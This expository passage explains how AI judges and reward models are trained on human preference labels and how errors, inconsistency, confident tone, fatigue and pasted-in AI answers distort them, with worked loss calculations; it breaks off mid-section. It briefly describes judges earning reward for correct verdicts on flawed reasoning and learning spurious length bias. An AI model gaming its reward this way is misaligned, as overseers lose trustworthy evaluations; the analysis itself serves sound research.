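# Choosing which human judgments to train an AI judge on: filtering out errors, inconsistencies and irrelevant content

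## How an AI judge is fitted to human reviewers' judgments

An AI judge, or evaluator model, scores, compares or criticises the outputs of other AI systems in place of a human reviewer. Developers use judges mostly because human review is slow and expensive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using people's choices between pairs of one- to two-second video clips. Such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so asking a person for every reward was impractical. The researchers instead fitted a second model to the choices and used it to supply the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. This method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became a standard way to train language models. Judges now also rank candidate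 answers and score answers on benchmarks.

An AI judge learns what counts as good from human reviewers, who make mistakes, contradict themselves and mention things irrelevant to quality. A judge fitted to all their responses learns some of these flaws too. One remedy is to drop some responses, give some less weight and correct others.

Suppose a user asks how many days lie between 3 March and 17 April, and the reviewing instructions say to count 3 March to 4 March as one day. The correct answer is 45, which is 28 days to the end of March plus 17 in April. Answer A says only "45". Answer B says "44", with a long, neat explanation and a table. A reviewer picks B and writes, "B is better laid out. A shows no working. 44 is right. The table was hard to read on my phone." A week later, the same reviewer sees the same pair and picks A.

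### What a judge produces and what it learns from

The simplest judge is a reward model, which gives each answer one number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual design as a language model with a small linear layer on top. This layer turns the model's internal representation of the last token (the last fragment of text) into a score. Some variants produce scores throughout the answer. An outcome reward model predicts at every token whether the answer will turn out correct. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, so it could in principle mark down the exact line where answer B loses a day.

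Other judges are generative: language models that receive the question, the two answers and some instructions, then write out their reasons and end with a verdict. They may need no special training. Under a well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which Lambert reprints, the model must compare the answers impartially on points such as relevance, accuracy and depth, ignore their length and order, and finish with a mark for A, B or a tie. Developers also train generative judges on human choices. In the basic version, as *RRC* (2026) describes it, the model learns to produce a label, A or B, that matches the human preference. In other versions, it first analyses each answer in writing. A critic writes feedback and may give no score.

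It remains unsettled whether generative judges or ordinary reward models are better. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that generative judges perform better on unfamiliar data, while Lambert writes that they tend to score lower than ordinary reward models on benchmarks built for reward models. Both claims could be true because they concern different tests.

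The human data used to train an AI judge comes in four forms: comparisons, scores, critiques (a reviewer's written reasons) and demonstrations (a person's worked examples of how to do the task). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used most of these forms to develop InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked model outputs. The demonstration set covered about 13,000 training prompts and the ranking set 33,000. For evaluation, the contractors also scored answers from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer gave harmful advice. Their demonstrations showed how to answer a prompt, but a demonstration for a judge can show how to review a pair of answers, including what a careful reader checks and the verdict.

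Most human judgments end up as pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so one badly misplaced answer can spoil up to eight of them. Pairs from the same ranking are also far from independent. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so the team processed all the pairs from each prompt as a group. Developers can also train a judge directly on scores, by penalising the squared difference between its score and the reviewer's. However, Lambert reports that the most common practice is to reduce scores to a chosen and a rejected answer and discard the size of the preference. Meta kept the size for Llama 2, as a margin by which the judge's score for the chosen answer had to exceed its score for the rejected one. It dropped the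 margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it at larger scale.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

A reward model gives single answers a number, but a reviewer's comparison concerns two of them. The link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for inferring strengths from the results of pairwise contests:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

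Here r_A and r_B are the judge's scores for the two answers, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts who wins. Because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores, adding ten to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point themselves, and they shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

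Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, a comparison of methods for cleaning such data, write each record as a triplet: the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The judge's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one is the reward gap. Training adjusts the judge to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising, on average over the records,

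loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.13 for a reward gap of 2, and 2.13 for a gap of −2, where the judge scores the rejected answer higher.

That expression contains only two scores and the order in which the reviewer put them, with no term for the chance that the reviewer was wrong. When the record has B as the chosen answer, training raises B's score relative to A's, exactly as it would if 44 were the right number of days. The strength of this push is 1 − σ(gap), so it is greatest when the judge's scores most strongly contradict the record. If the judge already scores the correct answer higher by 2, a mistaken record pushes at 0.88 of full strength, and a correct record at 0.12. If the training data include both of the reviewer's verdicts, B in the first week and A in the second, the combined loss is lowest when the two answers have equal scores, so training pushes the judge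 to rate a right answer and a wrong one as equally good.

The formula is probabilistic, so it allows for mistakes when the two scores are close. But the error rate it allows falls towards zero as the gap between the scores grows, and people still make mistakes on easy pairs. To account for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 that the human answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95% however far apart the scores are. The standard loss, used in InstructGPT and Lambert's textbook, has no such term.

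*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes in general terms how wrong labels affect judges trained on scores. If ρ is the probability that an item's label is wrong, the expected training loss on that item is (1 − ρ) times the loss against the true label plus ρ times the loss against wrong ones. Minimising this sum fits the judge to both true and wrong labels. The harm depends on how many labels are wrong and which items have them.

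Generative judges inherit the same assumption by another route. Their usual training, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, pays a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the recorded label and 0 when it doesn't. With only two possible verdicts, a judge can collect the reward for bad reasons. On HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human reviewers also wrote critiques, the reasons were flawed behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a small specialised judge. (These are 2025 models or older, and "flawed" meant too little overlap with the human critique, as measured by Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. Some of those reasons may have been perfectly good ones that the reviewer left out.)

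That paper's remedy is to add a bonus to the reward of 1 for a correct verdict when the main points of the judge's critique sufficiently match the reviewer's. Two small judges trained this way did better on held-out comparisons than the same judges trained on verdicts alone. But the bonus assumes that the reviewer's critique is right, as well as the label. For the first-week record in the dates case, a judge that picked B and wrote "44 is the correct count" would probably earn the bonus.

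### Calibration, agreement and kappa

People who build judges often call fitting a judge's verdicts to human judgments "calibration", and the word has that meaning below. In statistics, a forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A reward model can also be calibrated in this statistical sense, because the Bradley–Terry formula turns its scores into probabilities. Among all the pairs where it gives the first answer an 80% chance of being chosen, reviewers should choose that answer 80% of the time. A judge that meets this standard can still give wrong verdicts. If 70% of reviewers choose a wrong answer, a judge that gives that answer a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated in the statistical sense but ranks the wrong answer first. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch and Jaakkola, 2022) uses "selective calibration" for an unrelated technique for classifiers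 that can abstain, in which a second network rejects inputs on which the classifier's confidence is unreliable.

Developers test the fit by comparing the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on items kept out of training. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. In the same study, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the judgments of four fifths of the contractors. The models predicted the remaining contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors whose judgments were used in training.

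Some agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it, and *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* writes out the formula:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned verdicts at random but kept their own overall proportions. It equals the sum, across categories, of the product of the two raters' shares. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If two reviewers each pick the first-listed answer half the time, P_e is 0.5, and 72.6% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.45.

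Correcting for chance matters most when one verdict is rare. Suppose two reviewers check 100 answers for harmful advice and each flags five. They agree on 92 of the 100 but flag only one answer in common. Chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5, so kappa is about 0.16. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) found this pattern among three language models that labelled the same answers with identical prompts. In one category, nearly every label was "false" and percentage agreement was high, but the models disagreed on which answers were the exceptions. Average kappa across the comparisons was 0.118. The gap is usually smaller. A review of medical uses, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), cites a dataset with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

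A judge's kappa is hard to interpret without the kappa between human reviewers for comparison. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six people each checked 30 responses against a rubric. The judge matched them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and they matched one another 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76), so on that rubric the judge agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. A judge's kappa also varies with the items it judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 against human annotators when validating medical concepts and 0.24 when the concepts had been altered. Neither percentage agreement nor kappa measures whether judgments are correct, because two reviewers who accept the same wrong answer still count as agreeing.

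### One response, taken apart

An error is a judgment or statement that the reviewer would withdraw after seeing the relevant facts or instructions. An inconsistency occurs when the same reviewer gives different verdicts on the same item or on equivalent items. Irrelevant content is anything that has no bearing on the quality the judge is meant to measure.

| What the reviewer did or wrote | What it is |
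|---|---|
| "44 is right." | Error. The count is 45. |
| Picked B in the first week | Error, if the choice rested on the wrong count |
| Picked A a week later | Inconsistent with the first verdict, though correct |
| "The table was hard to read on my phone." | Irrelevant content: a fact about the phone |
| "A shows no working." | Usable criticism, true and to the point |
| "B is better laid out." | True. Irrelevant if the judge is to measure correctness, usable if it is to measure clarity |

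Some of these entries are less certain than they look. "44 is right" is an error only because the instructions fix how to count. Without them, 44 would be defensible as the number of whole days strictly between the two dates. The reviewer might still choose B after the correction, if they care more about seeing the method than about being one day out. The second of the two inconsistent verdicts is correct, but someone who had only the two records, without the arithmetic, could not know that.

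A developer can select from this material at four levels. The first is the single judgment, where the developer can delete the first-week comparison, reverse it, or give it less weight. The second is the reviewer, where a record of many such reversals would justify trusting everything from this person a little less. The third is the parts of a response, where the developer can keep "A shows no working" and cut the sentences about 44 and the phone. The fourth is the criterion. If the judge is meant to measure correctness, the developer can arrange training so that neat layout stops affecting the score, even when every reviewer consistently likes it.

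Deleting the whole first-week response removes the wrong verdict and the wrong count, but it also removes the reviewer's fair complaint about answer A.

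## How errors, inconsistencies and irrelevant content enter human judgments

The reviewer in the dates example may have picked B because they miscounted, or because they were tired and the table looked convincing. They may also have cared more about seeing the method than about the answer, or had no real preference and picked one arbitrarily. The training record is the same in each case, with B chosen and A rejected. To tell the causes apart, researchers need more evidence, such as another reviewer's verdict on the same pair or a second verdict from the same reviewer.

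### Second opinions on a public dataset

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) rechecked a sample of Anthropic-HH, a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot answers. They randomly drew 80 pairs from each of the dataset's two parts, helpfulness and harmlessness. Three members of their laboratory, all familiar with the dataset, judged each pair and noted their reasons. The original reviewers had to choose one answer, but the new ones could also mark both as good or both as bad. The team used the majority verdict of the three new reviewers.

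In 25% of the pairs, the majority preferred the answer that the original reviewer had rejected. In another 25%, the majority found both answers bad. Some of the reversals are presumably differences between defensible opinions rather than errors in the original labels, since the three new reviewers agreed with one another only moderately (0.46 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters) and could decide for themselves what "better" meant.

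The team then read the notes on the reversed pairs, the pairs where both answers were bad, and the pairs where the new reviewers disagreed with each other. They identified six sources of unreliability from these notes and published each source's share for the last two groups.

| Source | Example from the dataset | Share of low-agreement pairs | Share of "both bad" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the original reviewer | A user asks for more date ideas, and the chosen answer offers none | 2% | 0% |
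| Subjective request, missing context | Sights in San Diego, for a user who may like Lego or shopping | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | One answer recommends reading software, the other first asks about the budget | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | Two weak answers on meeting people, which some readers find useless and others slightly useful | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | Both help to plan a burglary | 0% | 39% |
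| False or irrelevant content in both answers | Neither answer understands the user's joke | 4% | 36% |

Plain mistakes look rare here, but the shares exclude reversed pairs, where most mistakes would appear. The example in the first row is a reversed pair.

Reviewers would stand by most of the judgments that come from the other sources. Someone who prefers a quick recommendation to a clarifying question, for example, will still prefer it after seeing all the facts. A later section covers how to tell such differences of view from errors. The form also causes some of the trouble. It had no "both are bad" button, so the original reviewer had to choose between two ways of helping a burglar, and either choice would have gone into the data as a preference.

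### Verdicts with no settled preference behind them

Reviewers can also give a verdict on something they have no opinion about. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens often, drawing on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers were often barely related. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so describing the same risk as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate" leads to different choices.

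Ghafouri and colleagues sort reviewers' responses into four categories. A *non-attitude* is an answer with no preference behind it. A *constructed preference* is one the reviewer forms on the spot and that may differ next time. A *measurement artifact* comes from the task, for instance when a reviewer misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the answer. The last category is the *genuine preference*, which may still be somewhat unsettled. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or down-weight non-attitudes, treat constructed preferences with caution, fix the task or screen reviewers to address artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

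To separate these, they propose four tests of consistency:

- **Over time:** the reviewer sees the same item again later. Large swings suggest a non-attitude.
- **Across wordings:** the reviewer sees the same request in different words. Large swings suggest a constructed preference.
- **Across orders:** the reviewer sees the same two answers in reverse order. A changed verdict suggests carelessness.
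- **Across items:** the reviewer judges different items that involve the same value. Incoherent verdicts suggest a non-attitude or a real but unsettled view.

When reviewers choose between two answers, the first test scores each reviewer by the share of repeated items on which they give the same verdict. A reviewer who chooses by tossing a coin scores about 0.5. This kind of test can't detect a reviewer who consistently reads "helpful" as "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

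The team applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers. They found 44 cases where one person gave the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the constructed preferences, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could be read as balanced or evasive. In one of the artifacts, the chatbot had only repeated the question, and one person scored this 1 and 47.

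These shares depend heavily on interpretation. The researchers classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, largely because they judged that nobody could plausibly hold a preference about such exchanges. But these inconsistencies could have other causes, such as a reviewer sincerely scoring each answer relative to the last few they saw. The researchers also acknowledge that they looked only at inconsistent cases, so the 57% doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among judgments in general.

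To test whether people rated consistently across wordings, the researchers used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They chose three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where one person had rated both prompts in a pair, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. In four other pairs, the researchers considered one prompt clearly worse. People rated the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9% of 392 cases.

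### Should similar prompts get the same score?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the median PRISM reviewer gave conflicting scores, 15 or more points apart, on 56.4% of the similar-prompt pairs they had rated, compared with 36.7% for PluriHarms. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is routine and not the fault of a few bad reviewers.

I​t matters what counts as a pair, though. Their software measured how similar the prompts were, while PRISM's scores are for answers. An appendix breaks down 136 of the conflicting PRISM pairs. The prompts were identical in 135, but the answers were identical in only 65. In the rest, the reviewer was scoring two different answers to the same question, and someone who gives a good answer 85 and a bad one 40 is doing the job properly. Another check in the appendix points the same way. As the researchers raised the required similarity from loosely related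 prompts to identical ones, the share of conflicting pairs stayed at 54–55%. If the conflicts came from reviewers treating equivalent items erratically, one would expect the share to change as the items became more alike. (The paper's counts are also hard to reconcile. The main text has 683 candidate pairs in PRISM, 19.9% of them conflicting, and the appendix has 43,933 at the same threshold, 54.9% of them conflicting.)

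The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem, because it includes the four pairs whose prompts the researchers considered different. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the reviewer had rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should. Even the pairs treated as equivalent, a decision made by a single researcher, are debatable. In one pair, the first prompt is a question about how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the second is a request for detailed steps without that restriction. The study's best evidence of inconsistency is therefore the 44 exact repeats and, with some reservations, the three reworded pairs. They show that large swings happen, but they can't support the claim that a typical reviewer contradicts themselves half the time.

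The study's other main result concerns what happens when a developer removes inconsistent reviewers. Here the researchers used a different measure, the inconsistency ratio:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a reviewer's ratings within one harm theme / variance expected from the same number of that reviewer's ratings drawn at random

A theme is a topic such as child harm or privacy. A ratio well below 1 means the reviewer treats prompts on that theme alike. Reviewers below the median ratio rated content 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than those above it. The researchers simulated majority votes among five reviewers, with 50 as the cutoff between harmful and harmless. Using only reviewers below the median changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

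This discards half of the reviewers, which would change some labels whatever the reason for discarding them. In the appendix, keeping only the more consistent half flipped the labels of 17 prompts, and keeping only the less consistent half flipped 11. The ratio also penalises people who see real differences between a mild and a severe prompt on the same theme. The choice of reviewers affects the labels, and here it made them stricter, but nobody has shown that the stricter labels are more accurate. Whether such filtering improves a reward model remains an open question, according to the paper.

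Age, education, politics, religion and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in reviewers' consistency, so they would be of little help to a developer trying to predict who will be inconsistent. The ratio varied more between harm themes (variance 0.036) than between reviewers (0.008), which suggests that inconsistency depends more on the topic than on the person.

### How often reviewers agree, with themselves and with each other

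Showing people the same two answers again measures inconsistency more directly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions taken from their own ChatGPT histories. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote both answers in each pair, one with access to personal facts about the user and one without. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. This rose to 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and fell to 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

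These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what some other user wanted. They still agreed with themselves less often than InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another (72.6%), although the tasks were very different. Suppose a reviewer has a settled preference but records the opposite with probability p, independently each time. Two verdicts on the same pair then match with probability

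(1 − p)² + p²

This comes to 68% when p is 20%. The same calculation gives a flip rate of about 15% for "much better" verdicts and 29% for "slightly better" ones. These figures are rough, since with only 75 comparisons the true agreement rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 78%. Some participants may have changed their minds, and a move to "about the same" counted as a disagreement. The calculation also misses any mistake that a person makes both times.

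Inconsistency looks milder on a finer scale. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), reviewers rated how similar two answers were from 1 to 5, then rated some pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. They repeated their exact overall rating in 16 of 24 cases, about the same proportion as above, but the average change was only a third of a point. But if a developer converts quality scores into a chosen and a rejected answer, a one-point shift can reverse the label.

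Agreement between reviewers depends heavily on the task. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, to measure agreement in 14 text-labelling studies. Average alpha was 0.61 in the seven studies with higher agreement and 0.28 in the other seven. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people compared 400 pairs of replies in conversations about dementia care and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, close to the 0.46 on Anthropic-HH. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), by contrast, nine people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.967. Correlations that high are easier to get when some answers are excellent and others useless, and they may be a poor guide to how well people agree when answers are close in quality.

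Ties account for much of the disagreement in some tasks. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human reviewers comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44.0% of the time and directly contradicted each other 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one reviewer saw a tie and the other had a preference. A form without a tie option would have forced the reviewer who saw a tie to choose one of the ideas.

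### Tone, first impressions and errors that take effort to find

Irrelevant content mostly enters when something easy to notice stands in for something hard to check. The classic study is by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, who used models that are now long out of date. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 outputs for ten types of error, and a different group gave the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request cost the most. Factual errors cost much less, as did misreporting information that the user had supplied. (Four types had no measurable effect, but these were also the rarest.)

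The crowdworkers agreed more on problems that were easier to spot. On a chance-corrected measure, their agreement ranged from 0.94 for refusals, which are obvious at a glance, to 0.64 for factual errors, which can take a search to find.

First impressions also affected the detailed checks. The researchers included some answers that belonged to a different question. Reviewers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the question. The reviewers were paying attention, since they rated the misplaced answer below the answer next to it more than 97% of the time. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people decide early on that an answer is bad and then find more wrong with it. The checklist also influenced overall scores, which tracked the listed errors more closely among reviewers who had to look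 for them than among people who never saw the list.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously or with great authority. Crowdworkers checked the results for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. They found the following rates of factual errors.

| Tone of the answer | Factual errors reported by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
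|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed errors at every tone, and they reported the fewest in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' rates come from only about 50 or 60 answers per tone, and the people checking had a hypothesis about the outcome, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the gap between the two groups' error rates grew from about 5 points to 22 as the tone became more confident. A judge trained on the crowdworkers' reports would learn to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy.

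### Fatigue, haste and pasted-in AI text

Tired reviewers may start to repeat the same label. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at first to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. Two of the three also produced a growing number of runs of five or more, in the same batches where agreement fell most steeply. This is consistent with people labelling without paying much attention, although a batch with more texts of one kind would also produce longer runs.

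There is less evidence on fatigue among people comparing AI answers. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour when reviewers chose between two answers and by 0.03 per hour when they used a new rating method. But only five reviewers used each method, and the people who ran the trial had invented the new one.

Speed alone is a poor sign of carelessness. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), reviewers read 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each and rated every pair on six dimensions. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Finishing a pair in 108 seconds would mean reading more than 550 words a minute, with no time left for the ratings. The researchers kept their fastest reviewer, a professional reader whose pace was steady throughout, and found that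 leaving this person out changed the overall win rates by at most 1.9 points. This result is reassuring about the averages, but it is weaker evidence about the individual judgments, which an AI judge trains on, because one person's random choices would also tend to have little effect on a group average.

Some reviewers hand the work to a chatbot. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) gives the best estimate of how common this is on Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants. When asked, 11.3% of participants admitted using AI for at least one submission. The researchers also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly, and found AI help with multiple-choice answers as well as free text in 1.00% of their 712,930 submissions. The true rate could be higher, because people who donate their chat histories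 may be unusually honest and the histories wouldn't show help from other chatbots. Researchers recruiting on Prolific approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment.

A rate of 1% is compatible with other evidence that makes AI use sound more common. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers reported seeing AI-generated responses. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found significantly more AI-generated responses in surveys run after 2022 than in earlier ones. Even if only one response in a hundred involved AI, independently of the others, a study with 100 responses would have a 63% chance of containing at least one such response. The researchers who noticed AI text mostly went by its style, which is a weak test because fluent people can write like a chatbot and a pasted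 verdict of "A" or "B" has no style to judge.

### Random error and error in one direction

Some of these causes make a wrong verdict about equally likely in either direction, while others bias reviewers in the same direction. A lapse of attention is the standard example of random error. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a reviewer who judges carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. If the careful verdicts are always right, the flip rate is (1 − η)/2, so a flip rate of 20% would mean that the reviewer pays attention only 60% of the time. Misclicks probably behave similarly. So do non-attitudes and forced choices between two equally bad answers, as long as nothing else influences the choice. Often something does, because a person with no view of their own may choose by length, tone or whichever answer comes first.

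An assertive tone and a good first impression push reviewers in the same direction, and wording can too. In the nuclear reactor pair, the average harm rating was 79.6 for one version and 64.7 for the other, so the wording had shifted the whole group and not just a few erratic people. Reviewers with different criteria and thresholds each lean consistently one way, and their leanings cancel out only if the pool of reviewers is balanced. The effect of fatigue depends on which label the tired reviewer keeps repeating.

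Pasted-in AI verdicts are likely to err in the same direction because AI evaluators share some preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, AI evaluators chose the answer that used personal facts much more often than the users themselves did. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two AI judges gave exactly the same verdict 82.0% of the time, compared with 44.0% for the human reviewers. Reviewers who copied from a chatbot could therefore raise agreement and make a dataset look more reliable, while shifting its labels towards the chatbot's preferences.

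Adding reviewers reduces only one of these kinds of error. If five people judge a pair and each independently has a 20% chance of recording the wrong answer, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. But if the false answer's confident tone gives each of them a 60% chance of choosing it, the majority is wrong about 68% of the time, more often than a single reviewer would be.

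## What wrong labels teach a judge, and how the training loss can be corrected

If wrong labels are spread randomly across all items, the judge becomes less confident but still ranks the answers correctly. If they are concentrated in one kind of item, the judge learns the mistakes as if they were the reviewers' real preferences.

### When every label has the same chance of being wrong

Suppose reviewers who made no slips would choose answer A over answer B with probability p, and every recorded choice has the same probability ρ of being the wrong way round. A then appears as the chosen answer in two cases: the reviewer preferred A and the record is right, or the reviewer preferred B and the record is flipped. So

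observed probability = (1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p) = (1 − 2ρ)p + ρ

With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, A wins in 74% of the records. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge that fits an observed probability q gives the pair a reward gap of ln(q / (1 − q)). The gap is 2.20 when q = 0.9 but only 1.05 when q = 0.74. The flips therefore cut the gap by about half, but A still scores higher.

The order survives for every pair as long as ρ is below 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from both sides of the formula gives (1 − 2ρ)(p − 0.5), so with 20% flips each preference keeps 60% of its distance from an even split and stays on the same side. Large gaps shrink most:

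| Probability without flips | Observed with ρ = 0.2 | Gap without flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

When 20% of labels are randomly flipped, the observed probability that one answer is preferred can't exceed 0.8. The fitted gap between two answers' scores therefore can't exceed 1.39, and the judge barely separates a clearly better answer from an overwhelmingly better one. Flips also make each comparison less informative, so when two answers are close in quality, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons to be as confident about which one reviewers prefer as with no flips.

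Christiano and colleagues allow for 10% of answers being random. This is the same formula with ρ = 0.05, because half of the random answers are right by chance.

### When the mistakes follow a feature of the answers

Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed more factual errors when an answer sounded confident, so the chance of a wrong label depended on the answer. This is called item-dependent noise. The formula above still holds for each item if it uses that item's own flip rate, but a developer can no longer estimate the harm from the average flip rate.

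Suppose, for example, that careful reviewers choose a correct answer over a wrong one 90% of the time, regardless of length, and that the correct answer is longer in half of the pairs. The actual labels are never flipped when the correct answer is longer, but 40% are flipped when it is shorter. The average flip rate is again 20%. In the recorded labels, the correct answer wins 90% of the time when it is longer and 58% when it is shorter.

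A judge that adds up points for correctness and length can fit both figures exactly by giving 1.26 points for being correct and 0.94 for being longer. A correct answer then leads a wrong one by 2.20 points when it is longer, which corresponds to 90%, and by 0.32 points when it is shorter, which corresponds to 58%. Given two equally correct answers, this judge predicts a 72% chance that reviewers prefer the longer one, although no careful reviewer cared about length. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of this length bonus more precise. If the flip rate for short correct answers were 60% instead of 40%, length would earn more points than correctness, and the judge would score long wrong answers above short right ones.

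Something like this seems to happen in an experiment by Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), reported in *When Human Preferences Flip*. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the answering model on comparisons without a separate judge. The trained model still implies a score for each answer, so the researchers could check how it ranked pairs. On HH Golden, an easy set of comparisons, a small model trained on the original labels ranked 98.9% of test pairs correctly. The researchers then flipped the labels on training pairs that a formula selected using features of the answers, such as length.

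With 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy on unflipped test pairs was 93.5%, 83.5%, 73.3% and 58.6%. Given enough data, flipping labels at a uniform rate should not change the model's ranking. But these accuracies are close to 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, the scores expected of a model that had learned to reproduce the flips on new pairs.

There is also evidence of a lean towards length in real data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that preference data slightly favour longer answers and that reinforcement learning from human feedback greatly amplifies this. Some of the lean is presumably legitimate, because longer answers can contain more useful information. (A later section covers correction for length.)

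Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that reviewers' working conditions could have a similar effect. Months of reviewing distressing material, for example, might shift many reviewers' judgments in the same direction, even if the reviewers never influence one another. The paper offers no data showing that such shifts occur.

### How loss correction works

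A developer who knows the flip rates can keep every label and use loss correction, which changes the loss so that its average over the possible flips equals the ordinary loss on the correct label.

The general version is easiest to follow with labels on single answers, where 1 means good and 0 means bad. The two possible mistakes can have different rates:

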